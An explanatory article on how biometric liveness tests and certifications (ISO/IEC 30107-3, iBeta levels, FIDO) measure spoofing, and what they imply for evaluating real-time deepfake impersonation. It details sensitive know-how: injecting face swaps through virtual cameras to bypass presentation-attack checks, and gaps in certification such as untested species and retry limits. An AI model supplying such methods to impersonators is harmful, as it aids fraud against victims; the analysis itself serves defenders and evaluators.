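# What biometric liveness testing teaches about evaluating real-time AI impersonation

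## Live impersonation and the checks meant to catch it

Live impersonation means imitating a particular person's face or voice during a conversation, while the other party can ask questions and react. Mimics and con artists have long done this unaided. Software can now put a chosen face on a webcam feed or a chosen voice on a phone call within a fraction of a second, and some models carry on the conversation without a human speaker.

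Much of what engineers know about testing for such fakes comes from biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by bodily features such as the face, voice or fingerprints. A bank that opens accounts online by comparing a selfie with a passport photo has to check that the selfie comes from a living person who is there at the time, not from a printed picture. This check is called liveness detection. Laboratories have worked out in detail which fakes to test it with, how many to use, how to count the errors and what score counts as a pass. Developers and governments face a related problem when they assess how dangerous a new voice or video model is, which raises the question of whether they can borrow these methods.

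### The Hong Kong transfer

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering and design company, received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK, and then an invitation to a video conference about confidential transactions. The employee had doubts at first but sent the fraudsters HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers. Fortune (2024) reported the sum when Arup confirmed that it was the victim and that "fake voices and images were used".

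Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan of the Hong Kong police told reporters that everyone in the meeting except the victim was a fake and that the scammers had worked from YouTube footage of the real people. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) quoted him as saying that they had recorded the videos beforehand and held no dialogue with the victim. The security secretary, Tang Ping-keung, confirmed this in June 2024 in the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator. He said the fraudster ended the meeting under some pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant messaging. This fits the victim's memory, reported by The Standard, that the "CFO" spent most of the time giving instructions and then left in a hurry. The case is nonetheless often cited as evidence of live deepfakes. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026), a Brno University of Technology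 study of real-time face swaps, cites it to show that the threat is real.

The Standard also reported, citing police, that the scammers held one-to-one video conferences with Hong Kong staff. Tang's denial of any interaction concerned the group meeting, so the scammers may have used a live fake in the smaller calls, though neither account describes one.

The most famous deepfake video call was, as far as anyone has established, a replay. Hong Kong police believe that a second fraud, in May 2024, was also a replay, in which fraudsters used altered public videos to impersonate the boss of a trading company employee. They kept the employee in a conference for nearly half an hour and obtained almost HK$4 million. An earlier case is closer to what biometric laboratories test. In August 2023 the police arrested nine people suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swapping programme to apply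 to finance companies for online loans worth HK$200,000 in all. The Hong Kong government later counted only three reported deepfake frauds between January and November 2024.

Tang's answer also passed on advice from the police, who suggested asking the caller to turn their head up, down, left or right and watching the picture for anything odd. They also suggested using the conversation to test the caller's identity, and calling back before sending money. The head turn is an improvised liveness test that a recording would fail at once, but a live face swap might pass.

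The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives a rough idea of scale. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned artificial intelligence, about 2% of all complaints. Reported losses were just over $893 million, about 4% of the total. These figures are a poor measure of live impersonation because the label "AI Related" requires only that a complaint contain some reference to AI. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and the FBI says they involve chat messages generated in bulk and fabricated endorsements, some of them shown in video calls. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, accounts for $30 million, which covers machine-written emails as well as cloned voices. "Distress" calls in the cloned voice of a relative account for a little over $5 million.

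The count may also be too low. The FBI reports that investment scams of every kind cost more than $8 billion, and infers that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may be right, but total losses would also far exceed those linked to AI if most of the scams used no AI. Perhaps the clearest sign of live fakes is in the section on job fraud, which describes online interviews where the applicant's lips do not quite follow the voice, or a cough is heard but not seen. AI-related losses from job fraud came to almost $13 million, but the FBI thinks the usual aim is access to a company's network, which a tally of losses would largely leave out.

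### Three ways to impersonate someone live

An impersonator can't use a recording to answer an unexpected question, so they need software that produces the target's face or voice during the conversation. This software needs both sufficient throughput and a short delay. Engineers measure throughput by the real-time factor, the number of seconds a system needs to process one second of audio. It must stay below one, or the system falls behind. Delay is the time between input and output. Even a system with high throughput can respond late, because it must collect a slice of sound or video before it can start processing it.

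A real-time face swap puts the target's face on a live performer, who supplies the expressions, head movements and words. Firc and colleagues report that it requires only a single public photo of the target and a consumer graphics card. In their experiments, they matched performers to targets by gender and ethnic group, since a mismatch in either most reliably breaks a swap. Processing adds a delay, and their faked sessions typically took about a second longer than genuine ones to complete a requested gesture. A face swap doesn't change the voice, so the performer must either sound like the target or use separate software to change their voice.

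**A human behind a converted voice.** Voice conversion makes one person's live speech sound like another person's voice. The speaker still chooses the words and timing, and much of the intonation carries over. The software mainly replaces the timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognisable. The system in *Zero-VC* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) needs only a brief recording of the target and runs on a server processor without a graphics card.

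*MeanVC* (2025), another such system, collects 160 milliseconds of speech at a time. Its three components have real-time factors of 0.120, 0.136 and 0.066, or 0.322 in total, so processing each slice takes about 52 milliseconds (0.322 × 160). That makes the delay about 212 milliseconds, not counting the phone or internet connection. Guo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *SynthVC*, report 77 milliseconds from end to end. Li and colleagues reduce the wait to 20 milliseconds by converting each short slice without using the next one. Their figure excludes computing time, but at a real-time factor of 0.063 that should add only a millisecond or two per slice. Delays of this size would be hard to tell from those on a bad line.

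A face swap or converted voice needs a person on every call, but a full-duplex speech model can hold the conversation itself. It listens and speaks at the same time, so it can stop when the other party interrupts, or murmur agreement while they talk. *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model from NVIDIA that takes its voice from a short speech sample and its role from a written description. In the paper's tests, the released version began to reply 0.17 seconds after the other speaker had finished, and 0.24 seconds after an interruption. That response time is the whole delay before any network delay, whereas conversion software adds its own delay to a human operator's reaction time.

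PersonaPlex had a weakness that would matter in a long fraud. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that all 40 test runs of the unmodified model eventually turned into gibberish. It also presents a repair that kept all 40 runs intelligible, at a real-time factor of 0.75 on one workstation graphics card. An existing remedy also prevented the gibberish, but its real-time factor of 1.03 was slightly too slow for a live call. PersonaPlex dates from February 2026 and the repair from October, so the weakness could have served as a safeguard for about eight months.

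A cloned voice can score well on an automatic measure but less well with human listeners. *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an open dialogue model that copies a voice from a few seconds of audio and replies in under a second (the paper does not describe it as full-duplex). An automatic measure of speaker similarity gave it 0.81, against 0.73 for a human baseline, which taken literally would make the copy closer to the target than real human speech is. When human listeners compared its naturalness with that of the commercial system ElevenLabs, they favoured ElevenLabs in 57% of judgements and Chroma in 24%.

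An avatar can give a speech model a face. *AVTR-1* (Kravtsov, Ziganshin et al., 2026) animates a single source image in real time on consumer graphics cards, while a separate voice agent supplies the speech. Producing the image is less difficult than making the face behave properly in conversation. The face has to keep moving when nobody is speaking, react while the other person talks, and stop speaking soon after an interruption. *OmniMate* (2026) generates the face and voice together from several reference images and a speech sample. It is designed partly to prevent drift, the tendency of a generated person to look or sound less like the original as the conversation goes on.

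Avatars also differ from face swaps in what they can do on request. A performer using a face swap can cover one eye with a hand when asked, and the software then has to render the partly covered face. AVTR-1 generates head rotation and brow, eye and mouth movements from sound, but it doesn't generate hands, so it can't follow that request. This difference may not last, since the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists a system, Vidu S1, in which spoken instructions redirect a character mid-stream.

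### From the sensor to the decision

Where a fake enters a biometric system matters as much as how it was made. In the talk *Injection attack*, Carta (2025), who edits the European standard on injection attacks, marks nine points between the sensor and the final decision where an attacker can interfere. The table below groups them by stage.

| Stage | What happens | Where an attacker can interfere |
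|---|---|---|
| In front of the sensor | A person faces the camera or speaks into the microphone | **Presentation attack**: the attacker shows or plays a fake to the sensor |
| Between sensor and software | The captured images or sound travel to the program that analyses them | **Injection attack**: the attacker replaces the captured data with fake data |
| Signal processing | Software extracts the features it needs, and usually checks for liveness | Tampering with the program or with the extracted features |
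| Matching | Software compares the features with a stored record of the person | Altering the record, the comparison or its score |
| Decision | The system accepts or rejects the person | Overriding the result |

Only the first two rows matter for impersonation; the others are ordinary computer security. A rubber mask held up to a camera is a presentation attack, and so is a cloned voice played from a loudspeaker into a telephone. Feeding the same voice straight into the calling software, bypassing the microphone, is an injection attack. Carta explains that attackers like injection because a video shown on a screen loses quality when a camera films it, and modern systems easily recognise a screen. Injected video avoids both problems. Live face swaps usually arrive this way, through a "virtual camera", a program that other software treats as a real camera. Presentation and injection fall under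 different standards, so a product can pass every test for masks and screens without being tested against an injected face swap.

An ordinary video call follows much the same path, except that the checks at the end are made by a person, who must judge from the picture and sound whether the caller is live, and from memory whether the caller is the right person.

Laboratories call the fake itself, whether a mask, a replayed video or a live face swap, the attack instrument. Instruments made by the same method form a species, and testers report results for each species separately so that good results against paper photographs don't hide bad ones against silicone masks. A genuine person using the system as intended makes a bona fide presentation. Testers need plenty of these too, to check that a detector isn't stopping attacks simply by rejecting everyone.

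Liveness detection can be passive or active. A passive detector examines the image or sound for signs of forgery without requiring the user to do anything in particular. An active detector prompts the user to do something, such as turn their head, and checks the response. A recording made beforehand can't respond correctly to an unpredictable prompt, but a live face swap can because it copies its performer's movements. Checking that the head turned is therefore not enough, so in newer active tests the movement is also meant to strain the software until it makes visible mistakes, which a passive detector can then pick up.

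Researchers often sum up a detector's performance in one number, the AUC (short for "area under the curve"). Suppose the detector gives each sample a suspicion score *S*. Then

AUC = P(*S*<sub>fake</sub> > *S*<sub>genuine</sub>) + ½ P(*S*<sub>fake</sub> = *S*<sub>genuine</sub>),

the probability that a randomly chosen fake looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine sample, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Firc and colleagues measured 0.878 for a passive detector while users sat still, so in about 88 of 100 such pairs the fake got the higher score. (The same detector did better once users had to move.) An AUC does not say how many genuine customers a bank would turn away, since that depends on where the bank sets its threshold.

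Firc and colleagues obtained their 0.878 by testing one detector against two face-swap programs, and a lower figure could have meant a worse detector or better face swaps. A liveness laboratory tests defences, so it assembles a set of fakes and tries each vendor's product against them. A capability evaluation measures the attacker's tool instead. Someone deciding whether to release a new generator would have to keep the detectors, procedures and human judges the same while changing the generator. Which liveness testing methods still work for that purpose?

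## ISO/IEC 30107-3: how spoofing tests count errors

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing liveness detection. It defines the error rates, lists what a test report must contain and classifies known attacks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) published the current edition in January 2023 to replace one from 2017.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only presentation attacks, so it excludes injected face swaps. Its table of attack types includes computer-assisted voice conversion, but a laboratory would have to play the converted voice to a microphone. The standard prescribes no detection algorithm and sets no pass mark. Its requirements apply to the evaluation, so a laboratory can comply while testing a product that accepts half of all fakes, as long as it reports the result properly.

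iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), a customer guide from an American testing laboratory, confirms that a product cannot become ISO certified by passing the company's tests, since ISO sets no limit that would indicate certification. ("PAD" is short for presentation attack detection.) The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which oversees the laboratory's accreditation, also forbids iBeta and its customers to claim such certification.

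### What the laboratory tests

The standard's English text appears on nlfnorm.cz's page for the Czech edition, *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024). Every report must state which of three items the laboratory tested.

| Item under test | What the laboratory can observe | When an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | The detector's verdict or score | The detector classifies the fake as genuine |
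| Data capture | Whether the device takes a sample, but not why it refuses | The device takes a usable sample of the fake |
| Full system | The outcome of detection, quality checks and matching | The system accepts the fake as the target |

Data capture results are the hardest to interpret. When an iris camera fails to capture a printed eye, it may have detected the fake, or the print may have been too blurred to use. A full-system test comes closest to impersonation because the fake must also resemble the target. A silicone mask might pass as living skin and still fail to match the target's face.

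The 2023 edition added guidance on the people involved in a test. The "source" is the person whose features the laboratory copies, the "creator" makes the fake, and the "presenter" shows it to the sensor. In a live face swap, the person being impersonated would be the source and the performer would be the presenter. The software could count as the creator, since a creator can be a mechanism as well as a person. Laboratories must report how many people filled each role and how much experience they had with such attacks. Experience matters in tests of live fakes because a clumsy performer could make good software look harmless.

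### Why the worst species counts

The basic measure of security is the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), the share of attacks of one species that the detector takes for genuine. Suppose the laboratory makes *N* attempts with a species, and let Res<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if the detector classifies attempt *i* as an attack and 0 if it classifies it as genuine. Then

APCER<sub>species</sub> = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ Res<sub>*i*</sub>.

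To sum up several species in one figure, ISO recommends taking the worst:

APCER<sub>AP</sub> = max(APCER<sub>species</sub>), over all tested species with an attack potential of AP or below.

Attack potential is a rating of the effort behind an attack, including the time, expertise and equipment it needs.

Suppose a laboratory tries five species 150 times each. The detector never accepts four of them but accepts the fifth 45 times, or 30%. The mean error rate is 45/750, or 6%, but APCER<sub>AP</sub> is 30%. The standard uses the higher figure because attackers who can choose will choose the fake that works. *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers* (2020) scores detectors by their worst species for the same reason. The 6% would apply only to attackers who picked among the five at random. If the fifth species were an elaborate mask with an attack potential above AP,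 the calculation would exclude it and APCER<sub>AP</sub> would be 0%. APCER<sub>AP</sub> therefore means little unless the report also gives the attack potential.

ISO gives an example of two systems that each face ten species of attack, 100 times each. System 1 detects 90% of attacks overall, stopping every attack from nine species and none from the tenth. System 2 detects 85% of the attacks from each species. By the worst-species rule, System 1 has an error rate of 100% and System 2 has one of 15%, so System 2 is much safer. But if the operator can keep out the tenth species some other way, System 1 is the better choice. This is a good reason to publish the error rate for every species, not only the highest.

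Another drawback of APCER<sub>AP</sub> is that, as a maximum, it can rise but never fall when a laboratory adds a species to the test, so a laboratory that tests more species will tend to report a worse figure. Two products' figures are comparable only if both products were tested against the same fakes. The standard requires the per-species rates but not APCER<sub>AP</sub>, so readers may have to find the worst species themselves.

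Sometimes a system doesn't react at all. A laboratory might define this as no image appearing within five seconds. It must then report two further rates:

APNRR<sub>species</sub> = attacks of that species with no response / all attacks of that species

BPNRR = genuine presentations with no response / all genuine presentations

APNRR and BPNRR stand for attack presentation non-response rate and bona fide presentation non-response rate. ISO notes that a high APNRR can be good for the defender, because a system that doesn't respond gives the attacker fewer clues. But you can't tell from the APNRR whether the system recognised the fake or failed to register it. The laboratory also decides when a non-response counts as a classification error, which can change the other rates. If a detector accepts 10 of 150 attacks and doesn't respond to 50, its APCER is 6.7% if the laboratory counts those 50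 as stopped and 10% if it leaves them out.

### Both error rates at one threshold

A detector can reach an APCER of zero by rejecting everyone, so the laboratory must also report the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), the share of genuine presentations that the detector takes for attacks:

BPCER = (1/*N*<sub>genuine</sub>) Σ Res<sub>*i*</sub>,

where the sum now runs over genuine presentations. BPCER depends heavily on who counts as a genuine user. A fingerprint vendor might define proper use as use with clean fingers, and a laboratory that excluded everyone else would get a flattering result. ISO therefore requires the laboratory to define its genuine users and justify the choice.

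A stricter threshold stops more fakes but also turns away more genuine people, so APCER and BPCER describe a usable product only if the laboratory measures both at the same fixed threshold. Measuring APCER at a strict threshold and BPCER at a lenient one would make both rates look good, but no single configuration of the product could achieve both.

Buyers may see only one of the two error rates. *251006 Identy PAD Level 2 Conformance Letter* (Borgstrom, 2025) reports iBeta's test of a face liveness product on two phones. It gives an APCER of 0% but refers readers to the final report for the BPCER. iBeta has tested many products this way since 2018, and its website now lists the BPCER limit for each test, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometric PAD compliance letter listing to help buyers*. A limit rules out a detector that rejects everyone, but it is less informative than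 the measured rate.

Researchers often average APCER and BPCER, which does not conform to the standard. An average of 5% could mean that the detector accepts no fakes and rejects 10% of customers, or the reverse. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026) describes the average as deprecated but reports it for comparison with earlier work. *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) includes it among the ISO metrics, with 2.01% for its best model. The paper's detailed results show that every model recognised genuine people less reliably than spoofs, which the average does not reveal. ISO does allow one summary figure, the BPCER at a stated APCER. "BPCER20", for example, is the share of genuine presentations that the detector rejects when its threshold lets through one attack in 20.

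For a full system, the corresponding attack measure is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR):

IAPAR<sub>species</sub> = attacks of that species that the system accepts as the target / all attacks of that species.

IAPAR doesn't show which part of the system stopped the attacks that failed. A mask may have failed only because it was a poor likeness, in which case a better copy might get through. Like APCER, IAPAR falls to zero if the threshold is strict enough. *TetraLoss* (2024) gives an example involving morphs, which are photographs that blend two faces so that both people match them. One way of training face matchers generally gave a lower IAPAR than the paper's own method, but it left one matcher rejecting 17% of genuine comparisons at a threshold suited to border control.

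The 2023 edition therefore added the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR), which is the IAPAR plus the false reject rate (FRR), the share of genuine users that the whole system rejects. Both depend on the threshold *τ*:

RIAPAR(*τ*) = IAPAR(*τ*) + FRR(*τ*).

In ISO's illustration, a strict threshold gives an IAPAR of 0% and an FRR of 65%, so the RIAPAR, which is their sum, is 65%. A looser threshold gives an IAPAR of 41% and an FRR of 1%, for a RIAPAR of 42%. The looser threshold therefore scores better, although it accepts about two in five impostors and few banks would prefer it. RIAPAR gives equal weight to accepting an impostor and rejecting a customer, even though an accepted impostor may cost the bank a fortune and a rejected customer may only have to try again.

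The RIAPAR can also obscure changes in security when most errors are false rejections. ID R&D, a liveness vendor, gives an example in which 3 of 1,000 attacks succeed and the system rejects 425 of 10,000 genuine samples. The RIAPAR is 0.3% + 4.25% = 4.55%. If twice as many attacks succeeded, it would rise only to 4.85%. It seems odd that ISO rules out combining the two error rates for a detector but requires a sum for a full system. Laboratories must also report the IAPAR and FRR separately, and those figures are more useful.

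### Where "Level 1" and "Level 2" come from

Vendors often claim that their liveness products have passed "Level 1" or "Level 2" of ISO/IEC 30107-3, but these levels belong to iBeta's testing programme, not the standard. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a vendor's glossary entry, says confusing the two is the industry's most repeated mistake. A test report from FaceTec, another vendor, states that the standard defines three levels. Even iBeta's 2022 guide says the standard has "two main levels", a few pages before explaining that ISO sets no limits. The standard's chapter on "levels of evaluation" may add to the confusion, but those levels are the detector, data capture and full system.

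Gail Audette, who managed iBeta's biometrics projects, said in Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD testing benefits from government certification and level playing field* that iBeta based its levels on levels A, B and C, which Stephanie Schuckers had proposed. When iBeta discussed a third level with its NIST auditor, the auditor called it a business decision.

The table gives iBeta's rules for testing a detector alone. The time limits come from iBeta's *250725 Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025) and from Borgstrom, and the rest comes from the 2022 guide.

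| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fakes | Photographs, paper masks, short videos on a screen | Silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation |
| Materials per species | Up to $30 | Up to $300 |
| Time limit per attack instrument | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| Species and total attacks | 6 species, 900 attacks | 5 species, 750 attacks |
| Accepted attacks allowed | 0% | 1% |

The 1% allowance is hard to reconcile with reporting the error rate for the worst species. If iBeta applies it to all 750 attacks together, a product could pass even if it accepted one type of mask seven times, an APCER of 4.7% for that species.

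In June 2025 iBeta launched a Level 3 test for faces, described in the sponsored Biometric Update article *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*. Level 3 relaxes the limits on time and money. Testers use custom-made, hyper-realistic masks and adjust the lighting to suit the attack, and artists have made pieces that imitate the movements active liveness tests require. Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness* reported in January 2026 that Yoti, a digital identity company, was the first to pass. Other programmes set their own pass marks, including that of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, in *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025).

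### What zero accepted fakes can prove

The product in Borgstrom's letter faced five species, 150 times each on each phone, and accepted none. That doesn't prove that its true error rate is zero. If the detector accepts a species with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no acceptances in 150 attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>150</sup>. The highest *p* still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

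(1 − *p*)<sup>150</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/150</sup> ≈ 2%.

Iyer (2015), a NIST statistician, gives this formula and a shortcut, the "rule of 3", which puts the bound at roughly 3/*N*. If the true rate is 2%, an attacker who can keep trying has an even chance of succeeding within about 35 attempts.

The 2% bound applies to one species at a time. To be 95% confident about all five at once, a laboratory could use 99% confidence for each, which raises the bound to about 3%. Pooling the 750 attempts on one phone would lower it to 0.4%, but only for the average across the five species, which is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do.

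Passing a test without accepting a single attack is also partly luck. A detector that accepts one attack in 1,000 has about a 41% chance of getting through the 900 attacks of Level 1 without an error. According to Biometric Update, iBeta allows one retry after a failure in the testing phase. The retry raises the chance of passing to about 65%, even if the vendor changes nothing.

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is rarely true in a laboratory. Mansfield and Wayman's *Biometric Testing Best Practices* (2002) warns that the rule of 3 is over-optimistic for this reason. Ten samples from each of a hundred people provide less information than one from each of a thousand, because some people are easier for a system to recognise than others. If a mask of one person's face fails because the mouth is badly shaped, it will probably fail again on the next attempt, so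 repeating the test adds little evidence about masks of other people.

iBeta's 2022 guide specifies ten subjects for a detector test, so 150 attempts per species works out at 15 per subject. In the extreme case, where every attempt with the same subject's face gives the same result, the 150 attempts are worth only ten. The bound is then 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>, or 26%. The true figure lies somewhere between 2% and 26%, depending on how closely results for the same subject agree. Mansfield and Wayman recommend recruiting as many people as practicable before adding attempts per person. A test of live face swaps would need a variety of performers as well as targets.

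There can be even less evidence about genuine users. ISO recommends enough genuine presentations to satisfy the "rule of 30", under which a laboratory needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. iBeta makes 50 genuine presentations per species, or 250 per phone in Borgstrom's test. That would produce 30 errors only if the detector rejected 12% of genuine presentations. A good detector would reject fewer, so its measured BPCER is a rough estimate.

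### Fakes that nobody tested

The main criticism of these tests, which ISO accepts, is that the results give no information about species the laboratory didn't try. The standard's introduction explains why testing every species isn't feasible. Just varying the age, thickness, moisture and mixture of the materials in a fake fingerprint yields tens of thousands of species. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still wouldn't apply to the next new material. Even for the same species, a more skilled tester might get a higher error rate, so ISO warns that another laboratory may not be able to reproduce the figures.

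ISO argues, in part, that the worst measured rate is a more reliable guide than the average when attackers may bring untested fakes. The worst rate is more cautious, but an untested species, or type of fake, could have a higher one. If a product stops all five species in a test, it scores 0%, but a sixth might still get through every time.

A more convincing answer is to have testers search for weaknesses. The standard describes an optional two-phase method. The laboratory first tries a range of fakes, then concentrates on those that got through and improves how it makes and presents them. Under the strictest version, a fake that works once in each phase counts as a successful attack. Under Common Criteria, an international framework for security evaluations, an evaluator may go further and build a "golden fake" that reliably defeats the product. The product then fails, however low its error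 rates were in routine tests. Such a search can't prove that no better fake exists, but it is closer to what an attacker would do.

Audette warned that if certifiers publish a list of specific attacks, vendors will design their products to stop those and attackers will learn to use others. iBeta avoids this by selecting attack species to suit each product and not letting customers choose them, but this means two products with the same score of zero may have been tested against different species.

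The criticism is especially strong for AI-generated fakes because their makers can change them quickly. By ISO's definition, a new face-swap program is a new species, and a major update to an old one arguably is too. A bank whose detector stopped every face swap last year can't conclude from those results that it will stop this year's. The per-species rate is still useful for assessing the generator, because a higher APCER for the new program's fakes at a fixed threshold is evidence that they are harder for that detector to catch.

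## FIDO certification: attacker levels and pass marks

The FIDO Alliance issues certificates, so it has to decide how many accepted fakes are too many, which ISO does not do. FIDO is best known for passkeys, which replace a password with a secret key that a phone or laptop uses only after checking its owner, often by fingerprint or face. FIDO calls these devices authenticators and certifies their biometric part. In 2024 it added a second programme for face verification products, which compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document when someone opens an account remotely.

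Both programmes share one rulebook, and version 4.1 of January 2025 appears to be the latest. The FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* still listed it as active in August 2026, and Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, still cited it that June. (Schuckers, whose levels iBeta adapted, helped write the rulebook.)

### Levels A, B and C

FIDO sorts fakes into three levels by the effort behind them.

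| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a day | Under a week | More than a week |
| Expertise | Layman | Proficient | One or more experts |
| Equipment | Standard | Standard or specialised | Specialised or custom-made |
| Source of the face or voice | Easy: a social media photo, any voice recording | Moderate: a video or high-quality photo, a recording of a set phrase | Difficult: 3D data on the face, long high-quality recordings |
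| Example for face | Printed photo | Paper mask | Silicone mask |
| Example for voice | Replay of any recording | Replay of the victim's passphrase | Sophisticated voice synthesiser |

One factor is enough to raise an attack's level. A paper mask costs almost nothing, but making one takes some skill and a good photo, so it belongs in Level B.

Version 3.1 added deepfake video to Levels A and B in August 2023. A deepfake is Level A if it is made from a single photo with a cheap, readily available tool, and Level B if the tool needs several photos or frames of video. More sophisticated tools produce Level C deepfakes. In every case, the laboratory plays the video on a screen in front of the camera.

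For each product, the laboratory picks six species from Level A and eight from Level B. It doesn't have to test any from Level C, so a product can be certified without being tested against a silicone mask or a top-quality deepfake. The 14 species may also be fairly similar, because the FIDO Alliance counts each make of printer, phone or monitor as a separate species. However, the Alliance must approve the selection, and it requires the laboratory to tailor four of the Level B species to the product's technology.

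The levels simplify an older scheme from the BEAT project, which rated attacks on six factors. FIDO dropped two of them, knowledge of the product and access to it, because anyone can buy a phone and practise on it. BEAT also rated the work of devising an attack separately from the work of carrying it out, and FIDO merged the two ratings.

Formal security evaluations measure how much effort an attack takes, whereas FIDO fixes the attacker's capability beforehand and measures how often the attack succeeds. ISO/IEC 19989-3, the part of ISO/IEC's *Information security* (2020) that deals with presentation attacks, extends Common Criteria to liveness detection. Besides measuring error rates, the evaluator searches for a fake that works and rates the attack potential it required, which is how capable an attacker must be to get in. The standard is still in use, and *ShareID secures high-level certification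 across PAD and IAD standards* (Liang, 2026) reported a certification that covered it in September 2026.

### The pass marks

FIDO tests the full system, detector and matcher together, so its measure is the IAPAR. The laboratory enrols 15 people and makes one fake of each person for each of 14 species, or 210 fakes. It then tries every fake in ten transactions, which gives 150 transactions per species and 2,100 in total. A transaction may include several attempts. It ends when the product accepts or rejects the user, and should take no more than 30 seconds.

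| Certificate | Limit for each species | Limit across all species |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticator, lower tier (BioLevels 1 and 1+) | 15%, or 22 of 150 | None |
| Authenticator, higher tier (BioLevels 2 and 2+) | 7%, or 10 of 150 | None |
| Remote face verification | 7%, or 10 of 150 | Under 4%, or 83 of 2,100 |

(A note in the rulebook gives the last figure as 84, which is exactly 4%.) The overall limit for face verification does matter, because a product that let in its full allowance of ten fakes from every species would let in 140 and fail. It could still let in ten from each of eight species if it stopped nearly all the fakes from the other six.

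These limits are judgements, and FIDO has changed them. A January 2018 draft allowed error rates of up to 20% for eight of the ten species then tested and up to 50% for the other two. FIDO adopted a 7% limit in 2020 and added the 15% tier a year later.

Even the 7% limit looks lenient beside iBeta's zero or 1%. FIDO says vendors aim well below the limit to avoid failing by bad luck, and published results fit this. The FIDO Alliance lists iProov's face verification product with an IAPAR of 0.00%, for example. But a product that only just passes, with 10 acceptances in 150 independent transactions, could have a true rate as high as about 11% at 95% confidence. FIDO judges accepted fakes by the measured rate alone, although for false rejections it requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to fall below the limit.

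Buyers also see less than the laboratory does. The FIDO Alliance gives an IAPAR of 1.05% for a product from Aware, another vendor. This is probably the average over all the species, since it matches 22 acceptances in 2,100. It can't be the rate for a single species, because one acceptance in 150 is 0.67% and two are 1.33%. If it is the average, the worst species had a rate between 1.3% and 6.7%, the highest rate that would still pass. The laboratory has to report the worst figure to the vendor, but only the vendor may share that report with others.

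The laboratory sends the vendor its recipes and materials "well in advance of testing", so a pass is weak evidence that the product would stop fakes the vendor didn't expect. The laboratory must also check that each fake is good enough to use, for instance by trying it on a similar system without liveness detection, so that the product doesn't get credit for stopping a bad likeness. In an evaluation of a generator, discarding the bad fakes would make an unreliable generator look reliable.

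### When the camera captures nothing

Sometimes a product neither accepts nor rejects a fake because it never obtains a usable sample. Some products, for example, refuse to capture a suspected fake. FIDO counts this failure to acquire as a transaction but not as a successful attack, since the attacker hasn't got in. If a product doesn't react to a particular material, the laboratory may stop after three fakes and record an IAPAR of 0% for that species.

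A vendor can't exploit this rule by making the camera stricter, because the same failure counts against the product when it happens to a genuine user. If every attempt in a genuine transaction fails, FIDO records a false rejection, and it limits the false rejection rate to 5% or 7%, depending on the certificate. The laboratory must measure both rates at the same threshold.

### Five tries

An IAPAR of 7% describes one transaction, but a real attacker can usually try again. If each transaction succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* transactions is

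P = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.07 and *k* = 5 this is 1 − 0.93<sup>5</sup>, or about 30%. At the 15% limit it is about 56%.

An attacker could realistically get five tries, since FIDO requires face verification products to cut users off after five transactions. It gives the example of a phone that asks for a PIN after five failed transactions. FIDO recommends switching these limits off during the test because the laboratory needs ten transactions from each fake. The pass mark therefore doesn't reflect retries, although the product's security depends on them.

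The 30% figure assumes that each try is independent and has the same chance of success, which is doubtful when the attacker uses the same fake of the same person. Suppose a product accepts 10 of 150 attempts. All ten might come from one person's mask that works every time, while the masks of the other 14 people never work. Five tries against a randomly chosen person would then succeed about 7% of the time, the same as one try. The average risk would be lower than 30%, but attacks on the person whose mask works would always succeed.

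The true figure could also be higher than 30%. FIDO tells testers to allow for natural variation between presentations, but an attacker can do more, such as change the lighting after a rejection or switch to another species. A fraudster who doesn't care whose name the account is in can also move on to another victim. At a 7% success rate, trying each of 20 stolen identities once gives about a 77% chance of at least one success, without ever reaching a limit of five tries per person.

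### Injected fakes

All these figures concern fakes shown to a camera or played to a microphone. For injection attacks, version 4.1 requires only that the vendor of a face verification product document its protections and that the laboratory check the documents. Authenticators have no such requirement. The rulebook does recommend challenge-response, such as shining coloured lights on the face in random order or asking for an unexpected phrase, on the grounds that an attacker would struggle to generate the right reply in real time. It adds that future versions may include penetration testing.

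When the FIDO Alliance launched face verification certification, it described the IAPAR as a measure of resistance to "spoof and deepfake attacks". The IAPAR does measure resistance to a deepfake shown on a tablet held up to the lens, but not to one fed in through a virtual camera.

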